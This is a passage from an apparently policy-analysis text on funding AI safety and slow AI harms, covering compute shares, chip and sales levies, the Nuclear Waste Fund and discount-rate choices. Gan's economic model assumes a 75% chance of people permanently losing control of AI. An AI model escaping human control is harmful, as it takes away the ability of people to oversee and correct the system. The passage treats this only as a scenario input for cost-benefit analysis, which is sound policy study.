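A pathway also needs institutions that can still act when an indicator reaches its trigger, and they could lose that ability if humans lose influence. The 2040 decision on the Thames Barrier will require engineers who can judge the proposed designs and ministers who answer to the people the defences protect. A pathway for AI would have to fund independent statisticians and skilled human reviewers in its first stage, because every later stage depends on their work.

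## The case for fixed shares and levies on AI developers

Statisticians and skilled reviewers need salaries every year, including years when no indicator is near its trigger. A finance ministry that pays them must defend the cost in each budget, though nobody can say when the harm will occur. Some AI researchers and forecasters would charge developers instead, arguing that those who create a hazard should fund protection against it. The charge would follow a simple rule, such as a fixed share of research spending or a levy on chips.

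The main attraction of a fixed share is that it requires only honest accounts, not an agreed estimate of the harm or an indicator to watch. The amount it provides also grows with the industry without a new vote.

### Proposals for a fixed share

In *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress* (2024), Bengio, Hinton and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

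OpenAI had made a narrower promise a year earlier, in July 2023. It pledged to spend 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, on research into controlling AI much more capable than people. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the team doing this research, both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported the same month, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for it and never delivered the promised share. The pledge had no yearly schedule or named auditor, so outsiders could not check whether OpenAI was keeping it.

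Even if OpenAI had kept its promise, the amount set aside would have shrunk as a share of the company's total compute, because the 20% applied only to compute secured by mid-2023. If a developer's compute doubles every year, a fifth of today's amount is 1.25% of the total four years later.

In *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, proposes compulsory shares of current compute for leading American developers. At least 70% would go to serving outside customers and at least 25% to safety research. Developers could donate some of the safety share to outside nonprofits. At most 5% would remain for capability research, which makes models stronger.

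In principle, the group would prefer to limit the risk each company may run, as judged by independent assessors. But fixed shares are easier to check and harder to abuse. They apply equally to every leading company, so a government cannot use them to punish one it dislikes. The group would start the safety minimum at about 5%, low enough to be tolerable even if companies in effect spent all of it on capability research.

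### What developers disclose

Nobody can enforce a fixed share for safety without figures on how developers divide their compute, and few exist. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026), Anthropic proposed that the public be able to see this division. About 6% of the compute it used for AI research went to safety work in a sample week, which Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* dates to 13–20 July. For research led by AI systems, the share was about 12%. When work served safety and capability equally, Anthropic counted it as capability work, according to Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, so its safety figures are conservative.

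Anthropic did not give a dollar figure for safety research in the draft prospectus for its stock market listing, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. The company told investors that the returns on its safety investments were unclear, and that safety research competes with model development for compute, money and skilled staff.

A rough estimate is still possible. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* puts the company's compute spending for the first half of 2026 at $8.95 billion, including $2.38 billion on serving paying customers and at least $5.93 billion on training, research and internal use. If 6% of the $5.93 billion went to safety, Anthropic spent about $360 million on safety compute in six months. At that rate, its yearly spending on safety compute is about 70 times CAISI's entire budget. The estimate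 leaves out salaries and extrapolates from one week to half a year. It would be too high if internal use made up much of the $5.93 billion.

The proposals apply their percentages to different totals, so the table converts each into a sum for Anthropic over the same six months.

| Rule | Share applied | Sum for six months | Share of all compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's reported share | 6% of research compute | $0.36bn | 4% |
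| AI Futures Project, starting minimum | 5% of all compute | $0.45bn | 5% |
| Bengio and colleagues, compute only | a third of research compute | $1.98bn | 22% |
| AI Futures Project, full minimum | 25% of all compute | $2.24bn | 25% |

The starting minimum would require little more safety compute than Anthropic already seems to use. The full minimum would multiply that compute by about six, but it would affect capability research even more. Paying and free users together account for at most 34% of the company's compute, so a 70% minimum would more than double their share, with most of the increase taken from capability research. The package would therefore slow AI development as well as fund safety.

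Outsiders have tried to estimate how other companies spend their money, but with little success in estimating safety spending. The research group Epoch AI divides spending at Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai into research compute, other compute, staff and remaining costs, with no separate category for safety. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* uses a language model to classify companies' publications by topic based on their titles. This counts publications instead of money, and it is unreliable for comparing companies because Google DeepMind's index of papers is not equivalent to the selected posts on OpenAI's and Anthropic's websites.

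None of these figures separates slow harms from sudden ones. The closest is a $200 million commitment to work with governments to study economic changes and effects on society, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. That is several times what the British government gave its AI Economics Institute. But the commitment is voluntary, and OpenAI's experience shows that such commitments may do little to bind a company.

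Competition makes voluntary safety commitments harder to keep, since a developer that diverts compute to safety may fall behind one that does not. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic will slow down only if the whole industry does. A compulsory share would reduce this problem because it would apply to rivals too.

### Who gives up the compute

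Extra compute for safety has to come from compute that would otherwise serve customers or go to capability research. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Gan (2026) asks which source hurts customers less for the same reduction in risk.

In his model, one developer initially splits its compute between serving customers (45%), capability research (50%) and safety research (5%). At full speed, the developer takes 18 months to get from AI that automates programming to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually everything. There is a 75% chance that people permanently lose control of AI along the way. Safety research builds up knowledge that lowers this risk at every later stage.

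If the compute for safety work comes out of customers' share, stronger models still arrive on the original dates, but customers get less service until then. If it comes out of capability research, customers keep their share, but progress slows. Safety researchers then have longer to prepare for each new level of capability, but the developer also spends longer at each dangerous level. Customers wait longer for better models, and also for the compute that capability research frees up when the developer reaches the end point.

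A regulator in the model limits how much service customers may lose. In the main case the limit is 11.5% of what they would have received over the 18 months. Gan assumes that the value of service rises with the square root of the compute behind it, so customers can go from 45% of compute to 35.2%:

1 − √(35.2 ÷ 45) = 11.5%

This lets the safety share rise from 5% to 14.8%.

Suppose the regulator then wants one more percentage point for safety. Taking it from capability research removes 25% more risk than taking it from customers, and delays the end point by about 0.11 months. The cost of that delay depends on how much of the compute customers could use afterwards:

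- If they could use all of it except the 5% for safety, taking the point from research would cost them 68% more in lost services than taking it from them directly. Customers are the cheaper source.
- If they could never use more than their original 45%, taking it from research would cost them 6% less. Research is the cheaper source.

Taking compute from customers and taking it from capability research are equally good if customers could use 63.5% of all compute after the end point. The compute should come from customers if their share would be higher than that, and from capability research if it would be lower. The 63.5% refers to this future share and is not a recommendation for how much compute customers should have now.

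If customers fund the extra safety work and most of it is done early, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%. When Gan starts from 25% instead, the chance falls to 14%. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), where H is the hazard added up over the 18 months. The two results agree because the plan cuts H by about 49% in both cases.

These figures come from a scenario and are not estimates of the actual danger. The 75% is from an example the AI Futures Project used to illustrate a proposal. Gan also chose the productivity of safety research to fit the judgement in that example that strict regulation could lower the chance to about 40%. The fall to 51% therefore depends on assuming that safety research is highly productive, and it cannot show that a real developer would get the same return.

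The advice on where to take compute for safety also depends on the inputs. If capability research starts with more than about 64% of compute, taking it from research sacrifices less than taking it from customers, no matter how much customers could use later. Gan notes that Anthropic spent at least 73% of its compute budget on things other than paying customers in the first half of 2026, and concludes that capability research should give up the compute there. But that figure includes free users. Excluding them, based on Tom's Hardware's estimates, leaves about 66%, which still includes internal use, so capability research's share at Anthropic may be above or below 64%.

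Gan's results give more support to fixing a share in advance. He tested constant shares that a regulator must choose before knowing how well safety research works. In the ten cases where safety work did not also make models stronger, the chance of catastrophe under the chosen share was within 0.15 percentage points of the chance under the best constant share an informed regulator could have picked. Where safety work did make models stronger, the gap reached 5.9 points. Such work brings better models to customers sooner, which makes up for some of the service they lose, and an informed regulator would have used that gain to get more safety.

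The only harm in the model is permanent loss of control of AI, and reduced service to customers counts purely as a loss. For slow harms this is only partly right, because firms that get less AI service may also replace fewer clerks. Conversely, a rule that moves 70% of compute to customers would slow development of the most advanced models but make current ones more widely available, perhaps at lower prices. That could speed up the loss of work and dependence on AI systems even as it lowered the risk of a catastrophe.

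### Levies on chips and on use

A share of compute gives safety researchers access to chips, but a researcher following the same clerks for ten years mostly needs interviewers and employment records. A levy is more useful for slow harms because the government can spend the money on surveys, retraining or reviewers' salaries. It can also collect the money without first tracing a harm to a particular company, which liability would require.

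Gan notes that Jones ends his paper by asking whether a tax on GPUs, the chips that run most AI models, should fund safety research. Even a low rate could raise a lot compared with current public budgets. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest compute deals by stated value will together cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver the capacity. A 1% charge on them would raise about $1 billion a year, a hundred times CAISI's budget.

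A chip tax could not easily fund the 1% of GDP that Jones recommends, because by Lashkari's figure the tax would have to raise as much as all American investment in AI.

A tax on all AI chips would fall on others besides frontier developers. Epoch AI's *Most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI* concludes that most of the world's AI compute is probably used elsewhere. Such a tax would be poorly targeted at dangerous new models, but it suits slow harms better, since job loss and dependence on AI can come from wide use of ordinary models.

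Taxes also fall short when developers disagree about the danger, a result Gan attributes to *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* by Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles. An invented example shows one way this can happen. Two companies can each build a model that would earn 100 if it proved safe and nothing if it caused a disaster. One puts the chance of disaster at 5% and the other at 30%, so they expect to earn 95 and 70. A tax of 80 stops the worried company but not the confident one, even if both models are equally dangerous. A tax high enough to stop both would also stop worried companies from building models that were worth the risk.

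This matters most when the tax is meant to prevent a dangerous project. A levy that only raises money for surveys and retraining still works if the confident company pays it and continues the project.

Developers might also pass the levy on to their customers. They are less able to do so while chips are scarce, because a company that already sells all the service it can supply should already be charging the most customers will pay. Once supply catches up with demand, customers are likely to bear more of the levy. It would then only partly follow the principle that those who create the hazard should pay, although firms that save wages by using AI arguably share responsibility for lost work.

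### The Nuclear Waste Fund

The United States has already collected money from an industry decades before a cost fell due. Under the Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982, companies that sold nuclear electricity paid the government a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour, which they passed on to their customers. In return, the Department of Energy was to start removing the companies' used fuel by 1998 and eventually bury it.

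The charge raised about $750 million a year, but the burial site never opened. Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada in 1987, Nevada fought the plan, and the Obama administration abandoned it. State regulators and the nuclear industry sued, arguing that customers should not keep paying for a programme the government had dropped.

In November 2013 a federal appeals court agreed. The act required the energy secretary to check each year whether the charge matched the cost of disposal. The department's estimates of the fund's final balance ranged from a $2 trillion deficit to a $4.9 trillion surplus, which the court found useless for that purpose. It ordered the secretary to propose a charge of zero, and collection stopped in May 2014, when the fund held about $30 billion. Meanwhile, taxpayers were compensating power companies for the fuel the government had failed to remove.

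The fund is good evidence that a simple charge can survive three decades and several changes of government, but also that the money raised can go unspent. The American government had billions of dollars and no site to spend them on, whereas the Dutch have more flood defence work than their Delta Fund can pay for.

The court's reasoning is also a problem for the argument that levies need no estimate of the harm. Congress had tied the charge to an estimated cost, and the charge failed when officials could not produce a usable estimate. They knew roughly how much fuel existed, which is far more than anyone knows about the future loss of human influence over institutions. A legislature could avoid this by setting the rate itself, without requiring it to match a forecast. It would then need another way to stop collecting money that nobody was using. The law could name the first measures the levy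 must fund, such as a long-running survey of workers, and end the charge if the government had not started them within a few years.

### Whether the money would buy safety

A developer can meet any required percentage with research that achieves little. Requiring 25% instead of 5% guarantees more spending but doesn't ensure that the extra work is any good, and a company in a hurry to comply might fund whatever uses the most compute.

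Another problem is deciding what counts as safety research. When work serves safety and capabilities equally, Anthropic currently counts it as capability work, but a legal minimum would give companies a reason to count it as safety work. If 6% of a developer's research compute clearly served safety and another 15% served both purposes, the developer could report 21% without changing its research. A developer's accounts might not show the correct share either, because Anthropic manages its compute as a single pool and, according to Gan, based its 6% figure on best-effort labels for one week. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, provides for independent auditors but sets no amount of compute for them to check.

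The AI Futures Project would have auditors enforce publication so that they would not have to judge what counts as safety research. Developers would publish all the results, and most of the code, from work done with the compute set aside for safety. A company that used this compute for capability research would pay the whole cost but share the benefit with its competitors. Publication would also let other researchers judge the quality of the work, which partly answers the first objection.

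Publication also has drawbacks. Developers may keep their best methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them, and researchers would then learn less about the models that matter. The group would therefore allow some exceptions, such as code that reveals a model's design. It also accepts that some safety work will help capability research. It projects that the 25% for safety would speed up progress as much as adding another 5% of compute to the official 5% for capability research.

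Research on slow harms should be easier to publish, because a study of whether users become dependent on an assistant need not reveal how the developer trained it. The developer would still have to protect users' privacy, and might resist publishing results that embarrassed it or helped people sue.

A fixed share also stays the same when the danger changes. The AI Futures Project concedes that limiting capability research to a constant share gains most of the extra time while models are still relatively weak, although time is more valuable later. IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* suggests a conditional rule instead. If automated AI research crossed a threshold for severe risk, the government would encourage companies to move resources from the risky work into safer research, society's resilience or wider use of AI. Like a trigger in a flood plan, this rule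 would need agreement on what to measure. Wider use of AI could also make slow harms worse.

### Whether developers would move

Developers might respond to a levy in one country by building data centres in another, or they might lose business to foreign rivals that do not pay it. A compulsory share that cuts capability research is more likely to have these effects than a small levy, because it takes much more away from the research that keeps a company competitive.

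The AI Futures Project replies that the United States has some time to spare. It puts the American lead over China at about four to eight months, but says that much of China's progress comes from copying American models and methods, so China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped completely. The government could let the companies speed up again before then. This argument supports a temporary slowdown better than it supports a levy meant to last for decades.

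A permanent levy is safer if it is based on where the customer is. A government could apply it to AI services sold to firms and households in its own country, wherever the chips are, much as it charges value-added tax on imports. Developers could not avoid the levy by moving a data centre abroad, and foreign developers would pay it on the same terms. The levy would also match the location of the harm more closely, since a British clerk who loses work to AI needs the same retraining whether the model runs in Britain or Texas.

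A levy on sales would be harder to enforce for models that companies can download and run on their own machines, because there may be no sale to tax. A chip tax would reach domestic users of those models but not services that run abroad. To cover both, a government would need a sales levy and a chip tax, with a credit so that nobody paid twice, and this would make the rule more complicated.

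## How much a future harm counts today

A government can collect a levy on AI services without choosing a discount rate, but it needs one to judge whether spending the money is worthwhile. Protection costs money now, and much of the damage it prevents may be decades away. The choice of rate therefore matters more for slow harms than for the catastrophes in Jones's model, which happen within ten or twenty years.

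### How Britain arrived at 3.5%

From 2003 until October 2026, British officials marked down most costs and benefits in the first 30 years of a project by 3.5% a year, according to York Health Economics Consortium's *The Social Discount Rate Shift*. The rate comes from the Green Book, the government's manual for assessing spending proposals. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), guidance issued in February, builds it from a formula known as the Ramsey rule, after the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey:

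r = δ + L + μg

3.5% = 0.5% + 1% + (1 × 2%)

Here δ is impatience, the preference for having good things sooner even if nothing else changes. L is an allowance for catastrophic risk, meaning events unrelated to the project, such as a natural disaster, that would stop its benefits from arriving. L also includes a small premium because the benefits of most projects rise and fall with national income.

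The last term depends on how much richer people will be. Consumption per person grows by g, which HM Treasury put at 2% a year, and μ measures how quickly an extra pound loses value as people get richer. If μ is 1, an extra pound does half as much good for someone with twice the income. At 2% growth, people are twice as rich after 35 years, so a pound then does half as much good as it does now, before officials allow for impatience or catastrophe. More than half of the 3.5% comes from assuming that people will be richer, which is a problem when the harm might make many of them poorer.

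All these inputs are open to dispute. The guidance gives a plausible range of 0% to 1% for impatience, and estimates of μ from 1 to 1.5. British consumption per person grew by 2.2% a year between 1949 and 2016, but by only 1.7% a year from 1996. With L held at 1%, the rate ranges from 2.7% using the lowest of these figures to 5.3% using the highest.

HM Treasury lowered the rate to 3.0% for years 31 to 75 and to 2.5% for years 76 to 125. It used 1.5% for health effects, leaving out the growth term because an extra year of life is worth no less to a richer person. Under that guidance, if dependence on AI companions damaged people's health 40 years later, the damage would have counted about twice as much as an equal loss of wages in the same year.

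### The 2026 review

HM Treasury then commissioned two economists to check whether 3.5% undervalued investments with distant benefits. Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, kept impatience at 0.5%, lowered growth to 1.5% and raised μ to 1.25. They also subtracted half a percentage point for rare disasters such as very deep recessions, because the chance of a much poorer future is a reason to put more aside now:

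0.5% + (1.25 × 1.5%) − 0.5% = 1.875%

They treated this estimate as approximate. After comparing it with bond yields, a survey and other governments' guidance, they chose a discount rate of 2% for risk-free benefits and added 1 percentage point for the risk in a typical public project.

| Schedule | Years 0–30 | Years 31–75 | Years 76–125 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green Book before the change | 3.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% |
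| Review, standard projects | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.25% |
| Review, "social insurance" projects | 1.5% | 1.0% | 0.75% |

Social insurance here means protecting the whole society against severe shocks, for example by preparing for pandemics. Departments would need the Treasury's permission to use the lower rates.

The Chancellor, John Healey, confirmed the cut to 3% in the October Budget. The University of York (2026) reported that ministers had accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part, and that the government would review the rate every five years.

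Freeman and Groom want officials to stop testing how results change at other discount rates, because a present value should express the Treasury's single best view of social welfare. For projects that affect later generations, officials would instead publish the undiscounted costs and benefits year by year, so that people could debate fairness separately. This recommendation is hard to reconcile with their warning that long-term results are extremely sensitive to the rate and that nobody can estimate the right one without error. A minister deciding whether to fund protection against a loss 40 years away would want to know if changing the rate by half a percentage point reversed the answer.

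### The American rates

In 2003, the White House budget office told American regulators to report their results using discount rates of both 3% and 7%. The 3% rate approximated what savers had earned on government bonds after inflation. The 7% rate was the average pre-tax return on private capital, which the office included because it reasoned that public measures sometimes displace private investment. In November 2023, the Biden administration replaced both rates with 2%, mainly because bond yields had fallen, and allowed lower rates for the distant future. In January 2025, President Trump ordered the office to reinstate the 2003 guidance, which brought back the 3% and 7% rates. That guidance also lets regulators add a test at a lower rate when a measure has important effects on future generations.

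The table shows what a loss of £1 billion in 40 years' time is worth today under each rule.

| Rule | Present value |
|---|---|
| American higher rate, 7% | £67m |
| Green Book before the change | £265m |
| American lower rate, 3% | £307m |
| British review, standard projects | £322m |
| American rate under the 2023 revision, 2% | £453m |
| British review, social insurance projects | £579m |

A safety measure that cost £200 million and was certain to prevent the loss would pass at every discount rate except 7%. An American regulator who must report results at both 3% and 7% would therefore have one result in favour of the measure and one against.

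### Stern and Nordhaus

The best-known argument over discounting concerned climate change. In a 2006 review for the British government, the economist Nicholas Stern used a discount rate of about 1.4%, made up of 0.1% for impatience and 1.3% for growth, with μ set to 1. He included the 0.1% only to allow for the chance that humanity might not survive. Stern argued that people's welfare matters no less because they are born later, so a government should not discount it out of impatience.

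The American economist William Nordhaus started from the returns that investors earn. With impatience of 1.5%, μ at 2 and growth of about 2%, he got a discount rate of 5.5%. He also argued that a government leaves future people worse off if it puts money into climate projects that return 1.4% when it could earn 5.5% elsewhere. Over a century, £1 grows to about £4 at the lower rate and about £211 at the higher one.

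Stern's side had two good replies. First, nobody sets up the fund that would pay the £211 to the people who suffer the damage, and money may not make up for what they have lost. Second, market returns reflect the choices of people alive today, and a government can't infer from their impatience about their own spending how it should treat their great-grandchildren.

Nordhaus's counterexample to Stern's assumptions applies directly to slow harms. Suppose that climate change will cost 0.1% of consumption every year from 2200 onwards, forever. On Stern's assumptions, people today should be willing to give up 56% of one year's consumption to prevent it. The figure is high because a loss that stays at 0.1% of consumption grows as people get richer. When μ is 1, this exactly cancels the growth term, and only the 0.1% a year for impatience is left to discount the loss. Nordhaus thought this result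 discredited the assumptions. Stern's defenders can answer that the loss would fall on everyone who lives after 2200, though few governments could persuade voters to pay that much to prevent it.

How much the dispute matters depends on how far away the harm is.

| £1 billion lost after | Stern, 1.4% | Nordhaus, 5.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | £870m | £585m |
| 40 years | £573m | £117m |
| 100 years | £249m | £5m |

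How heavily a finance ministry discounts future harm affects few decisions about clerical jobs lost within ten years, but it could determine the whole budget when the harm is a permanent loss of human influence over institutions.

Freeman and Groom think people exaggerate the gap between discount rates based on ethics and those based on markets. In June 2026, inflation-linked British government bonds with terms of ten to 40 years yielded between 1.7% and 2.2%, close to the 1.875% from their version of the Ramsey rule. One participant in the York Health Economics Consortium discussion contrasted the new 3% rate with a five-year bond yield of about 5%, but ordinary bond yields include compensation for inflation, while the Treasury's rate excludes it. Returns on private capital are higher than bond yields partly because investors demand a reward for risk. So part of the disagreement is about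 whether spending on protection is more like buying shares or buying insurance.

### Not knowing the rate

Martin Weitzman showed in 1998 why officials should average present values, rather than discount rates, when economists disagree about the rate. Suppose 1% and 7% are equally likely to be right. A loss of £1 billion in 40 years is worth £672 million today at 1% and £67 million at 7%, an average of £369 million. A single rate of about 2.5% would give the same figure. The average of the two rates, 4%, would give only £208 million.

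The effective discount rate falls as the horizon lengthens, from about 3.5% over 10 years to 2.5% over 40 and 1.7% over 100. After a century, the average depends almost entirely on the 1% case rather than the 7% case. Weitzman later asked 2,160 economists for their preferred rates. Their answers averaged about 4%, but varied enough to support a schedule that fell to about 1% after 75 years.

Christian Gollier objected that the same uncertainty seems to raise the discount rate if the planner calculates what money today will grow to. Over 40 years, a pound grows to £1.49 at 1% and £14.97 at 7%. The average is £8.23, which corresponds to a steady return of 5.4%. He and Weitzman resolved the puzzle together in 2010. If investments have returned 7% for decades, people are probably much richer, and an extra pound does them less good. Once the planner allows for this, both calculations give a discount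 rate that is lower for harms further in the future.

The fall in the discount rate depends on the uncertainty being long-lasting. If the rate changed at random every year, high and low years would largely cancel out. Freeman and Groom tested this on British consumption from 1830 to 2025 and found that ordinary fluctuations were too small and brief to lower the long-term rate much. The possibility of a long era of slow growth does lower it, and many of the people they surveyed expected growth to drop towards 1% over the next century. They therefore recommended a fall of 0.75 percentage points by year 76, less than the full point in the old schedule.

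### A harm with no fixed date

Officials who do not know when a harm will begin may plan for the average date, which undervalues the harm. With an arrival rate of 5% a year, the average wait is 20 years. At a discount rate of 3.5%, a loss of D in exactly 20 years counts as 0.50D today.

The formula from the retraining example allows for every possible date. With arrival rate a and discount rate r, it is the sum of a(1 − a)^(t − 1) × D ÷ (1 + r)^t over all years t:

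present value = aD ÷ (r + a)

If a harm that would cause a loss D has a 5% chance of arriving each year until it occurs, and the discount rate is 3.5%, its expected present value is 0.59D. The same loss would be worth 0.50D today if it were certain to come in year 20, the average arrival date. For a loss of £1 billion, uncertainty about the date therefore adds about £86 million, because an early arrival raises the present value by more than an equally late one lowers it. If the loss were instead equally likely to come in year 10 or year 30, it would be worth 0.71D or 0.36D, and the average of 0.53D is also higher than the value in year 20.

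Doubt about the arrival rate works in the opposite direction. Suppose half of a ministry's advisers put the rate at 9% and half at 1%. The average rate is still 5%, but the loss is worth 0.72D if the first group is right and 0.22D if the second is, or 0.47D on average. Officials who entered 5% in the formula would therefore overvalue the protection. Planning for the average date would be a much worse mistake. The average wait is a century at a rate of 1%, which raises the average across both groups to 56 years, and a loss fixed at that date would be worth only 0.15D at a 3.5% discount rate.

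The formula also assumes that the harm could begin immediately. If employers need five years to reorganise before clerical jobs can start to disappear, and the arrival rate is 5% after that, the 0.59D falls to 0.50D.

### A loss that lasts

Slow harms usually cause losses over many years. Suppose a country loses 2% of its GDP every year once a harm begins, and that GDP would otherwise stay constant. At a discount rate of 3.5%, the permanent loss is worth 2 ÷ 3.5, or 0.57 years of GDP, at the moment it begins. Multiplying by 0.59 to account for the uncertain start date gives a present value of 0.34, or about a third of one year's GDP.

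British GDP is roughly £3 trillion, so the hazard would amount to about £1 trillion. A measure that lowered the arrival rate from 5% to 4% would be worth about £94 billion, about 4,000 times the £23 million for the AI Economics Institute. The inputs are invented, and nobody knows of a measure that would have this effect, but the example shows how quickly small permanent losses add up.

The present value of a lasting loss is more sensitive to the discount rate than that of a one-time loss. Both are discounted for the uncertain time before they start, but the later years of a lasting loss are discounted further.

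| Discount rate | Single loss D in year 20 | Single loss D, uncertain date | 2% of constant GDP for ever, uncertain date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 0.74D | 0.77D | 1.03 years of GDP |
| 2% | 0.67D | 0.71D | 0.71 |
| 3% | 0.55D | 0.63D | 0.42 |
| 3.5% | 0.50D | 0.59D | 0.34 |
| 7% | 0.26D | 0.42D | 0.12 |

Raising the discount rate from 3.5% to 7% would reduce the present value of a slow harm more than a gradual build-up over ten or thirty years would. If the loss rose in equal steps to 2% of GDP over ten years, its present value at a 3.5% discount rate would fall from 0.34 to 0.29 years of GDP. If it took thirty years, the value would fall to 0.21.

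The estimate depends heavily on the assumption of constant GDP, though. If GDP grows, a harm equal to 2% of GDP grows with it, so officials should in effect subtract the growth rate from the discount rate. This leaves 1.5% under both the old Green Book figures (3.5% − 2%) and the review's figures (3% − 1.5%). At that rate, the harm is worth about one year's GDP, three times the estimate for a constant economy.

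The cut in the discount rate to 3% does not change the present value of a harm that takes a steady share of national income, as long as officials lower their growth forecasts to match. Freeman and Groom complained that some departments had not kept their discount rates and growth forecasts consistent. A department that expected growth of 1.5% but still discounted at 3.5% would have valued the hazard at only about 0.7 years of GDP.

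### When the measure changes the risk

The 1% that HM Treasury includes in its discount rate for catastrophic risk makes sense for assessing a road, since the road would be of no use if society collapsed. But the reasoning is circular for a measure meant to make collapse less likely.

Suppose society faces a 1% chance of collapse every year, and the other parts of the discount rate come to 2.5%, for a total of 3.5%. A steady benefit of 1 a year is then worth 1 ÷ 0.035, or 28.6. A safety measure that halves the risk lowers the proper rate to 3%, which raises the value of that benefit to 33.3. Every other steady benefit society expects also becomes 17% more valuable. Officials who kept the rate at 3.5% would give the measure no credit for this. They should leave the risk of collapse out of the rate and count the reduction in risk as a benefit of the measure. If they also lowered the rate to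 reflect the reduction, they would count the gain twice.

A literal 1% annual risk of societal collapse would be startlingly high, implying a 33% chance of collapse within 40 years and 63% within a century. In the technical annexes to their review, Freeman and Groom judged that the old figure overstated this risk. They found that it combined existential risk, individual deaths and the chance that a project becomes obsolete, in unspecified proportions.

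Freeman and Groom kept the 1% but reinterpreted it as an adjustment for when a project's benefits arrive. Most public projects help most when the country is already doing well, as a road does when trade is brisk. People value such benefits less than ones that arrive in hard times, so officials should discount them more. Protection against disaster helps most when society is poor and every pound matters more, so for this Freeman and Groom subtracted 0.5% instead of adding 1%, which gives the 1.5% rate for social insurance.

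Only some measures against slow AI harms qualify. Emergency reserves fit the definition well because they would help most in Kasirzadeh's scenario, where accumulated damage ends in economic collapse. A retraining service for clerks, however, might be busiest when AI works very well and national income is rising fast. Judged on average consumption alone, the service resembles the road more than the pandemic plan, so it would be discounted at 3%.

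This sounds perverse, because the clerks would be poor even if the country were rich. Freeman and Groom would keep the discount rate unchanged and give more weight to losses that fall on poorer people. With μ at 1.25, a pound lost by someone on half the average income counts 2.4 times as much as a pound lost by someone on the average income. With this weighting, a £1 billion loss to such people in 40 years would count as about £765 million today at the standard rates, compared with £579 million at the social insurance rates without the weighting. For lost work, campaigners for a larger budget therefore have more to gain from arguing about these weights than about which rate applies. Freeman and Groom say that departments use the weights inconsistently.

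People who lose their say over institutions may not be able to buy it back, even if they are richer by then. Losses of nature pose the same problem, and Freeman and Groom recommend raising the value of what ecosystems provide in line with incomes, unless better evidence is available. If officials treated political influence the same way, its value would rise by 1.5% a year, cancelling about half of the 3% discount. Influence worth £1 billion at today's values would then count for about £584 million if people lost it in 40 years, compared with £322 million without that increase.

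For irreplaceable things, the review favours deriving prices from a target, as the Treasury already does for carbon. A government could decide that citizens must always be able to get a human to reconsider an AI's decision, then look for the cheapest way to guarantee it. The discount rate would still help it compare the costs of different methods, but would no longer determine whether the protection was worth having. Freeman and Groom also think irreversibility is better handled through option value than through a special discount rate.

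### If AI speeds up growth

The Ramsey rule links the discount rate to growth, which AI may raise a lot. With μ at 1.25, each extra percentage point of growth adds 1.25 points to the rate. The table starts from the review's 3% and holds each rate constant, without the later reductions.

| Growth per person | Discount rate | £1bn lost in 40 years | Lasting loss of 2% of growing GDP, 5% arrival rate |
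|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 3.0% | £307m | about one year's GDP |
| 5% | 7.4% | £58m | about 0.6 |
| 10% | 13.6% | £6m | about a third |

When the economy grows fast, a fixed monetary loss in the distant future counts for almost nothing today, because people would be rich enough to bear it easily. A harm that takes a share of income is also discounted, but much less. The case for spending against slow harms in a booming economy therefore depends on whether the damage grows with the economy. The cost of retraining one clerk might grow much more slowly than GDP, but the value of the income or influence that people lose to the owners of AI systems could keep pace with it.

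The calculation also assumes that the typical person shares in the growth. If AI raised average consumption but an ordinary household's consumption did not grow, a rate based on that household would be about 1.1%, and the £1 billion would be worth £639 million, twice as much as in the first row. Freeman and Groom ask the Treasury to consider carefully whether mean or median consumption should be the reference point for its distributional weights. The choice makes little difference when annual growth is slow and spread fairly evenly, but it could matter more than any other input if AI concentrates income.

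Since nobody knows how fast AI will make the economy grow, Weitzman's method applies again. If growth of 1.5% and 10% were equally likely, the effective rate over 40 years would be about 4.7%, well below the 8.3% average of the two rates, and the £1 billion would be worth £156 million. But this holds only if the harm is equally likely in both futures. Suppose there is a 50% chance of losing the £1 billion:

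- If the chance is the same whether growth is fast or slow, the expected loss is worth £78 million today.
- If the harm comes only with slow growth, it is worth £153 million.
- If it comes only with fast growth, it is worth £3 million.

Job loss is the slow harm most likely to come with fast growth, since the same AI systems could cause both. If growth is fast, a ministry that uses one discount rate for every scenario will overvalue protection for the average citizen but undervalue it for a clerk whose income has not grown.

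For projects large enough to change the economy's growth rate, Freeman and Groom recommend calculating the effects on people's welfare directly instead of using the standard schedule. They also want the Treasury to review its rate before the five years are up if growth forecasts change substantially. AI could change forecasts that much, and a higher rate would then weaken the case for many long-term safety measures just as AI was spreading fastest.

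## Whether money spent early buys more safety than money spent late

A discount rate compares the value of protection at different dates, but officials also need to know how much protection a pound will buy at each date. That depends partly on how much time is left to prepare, and forecasters' estimates of this differ by decades.

### How far apart the forecasts are

The AI Futures Project expects AI to be able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines such AI as good enough that a company would choose it alone over a team of the best human researchers working without AI.

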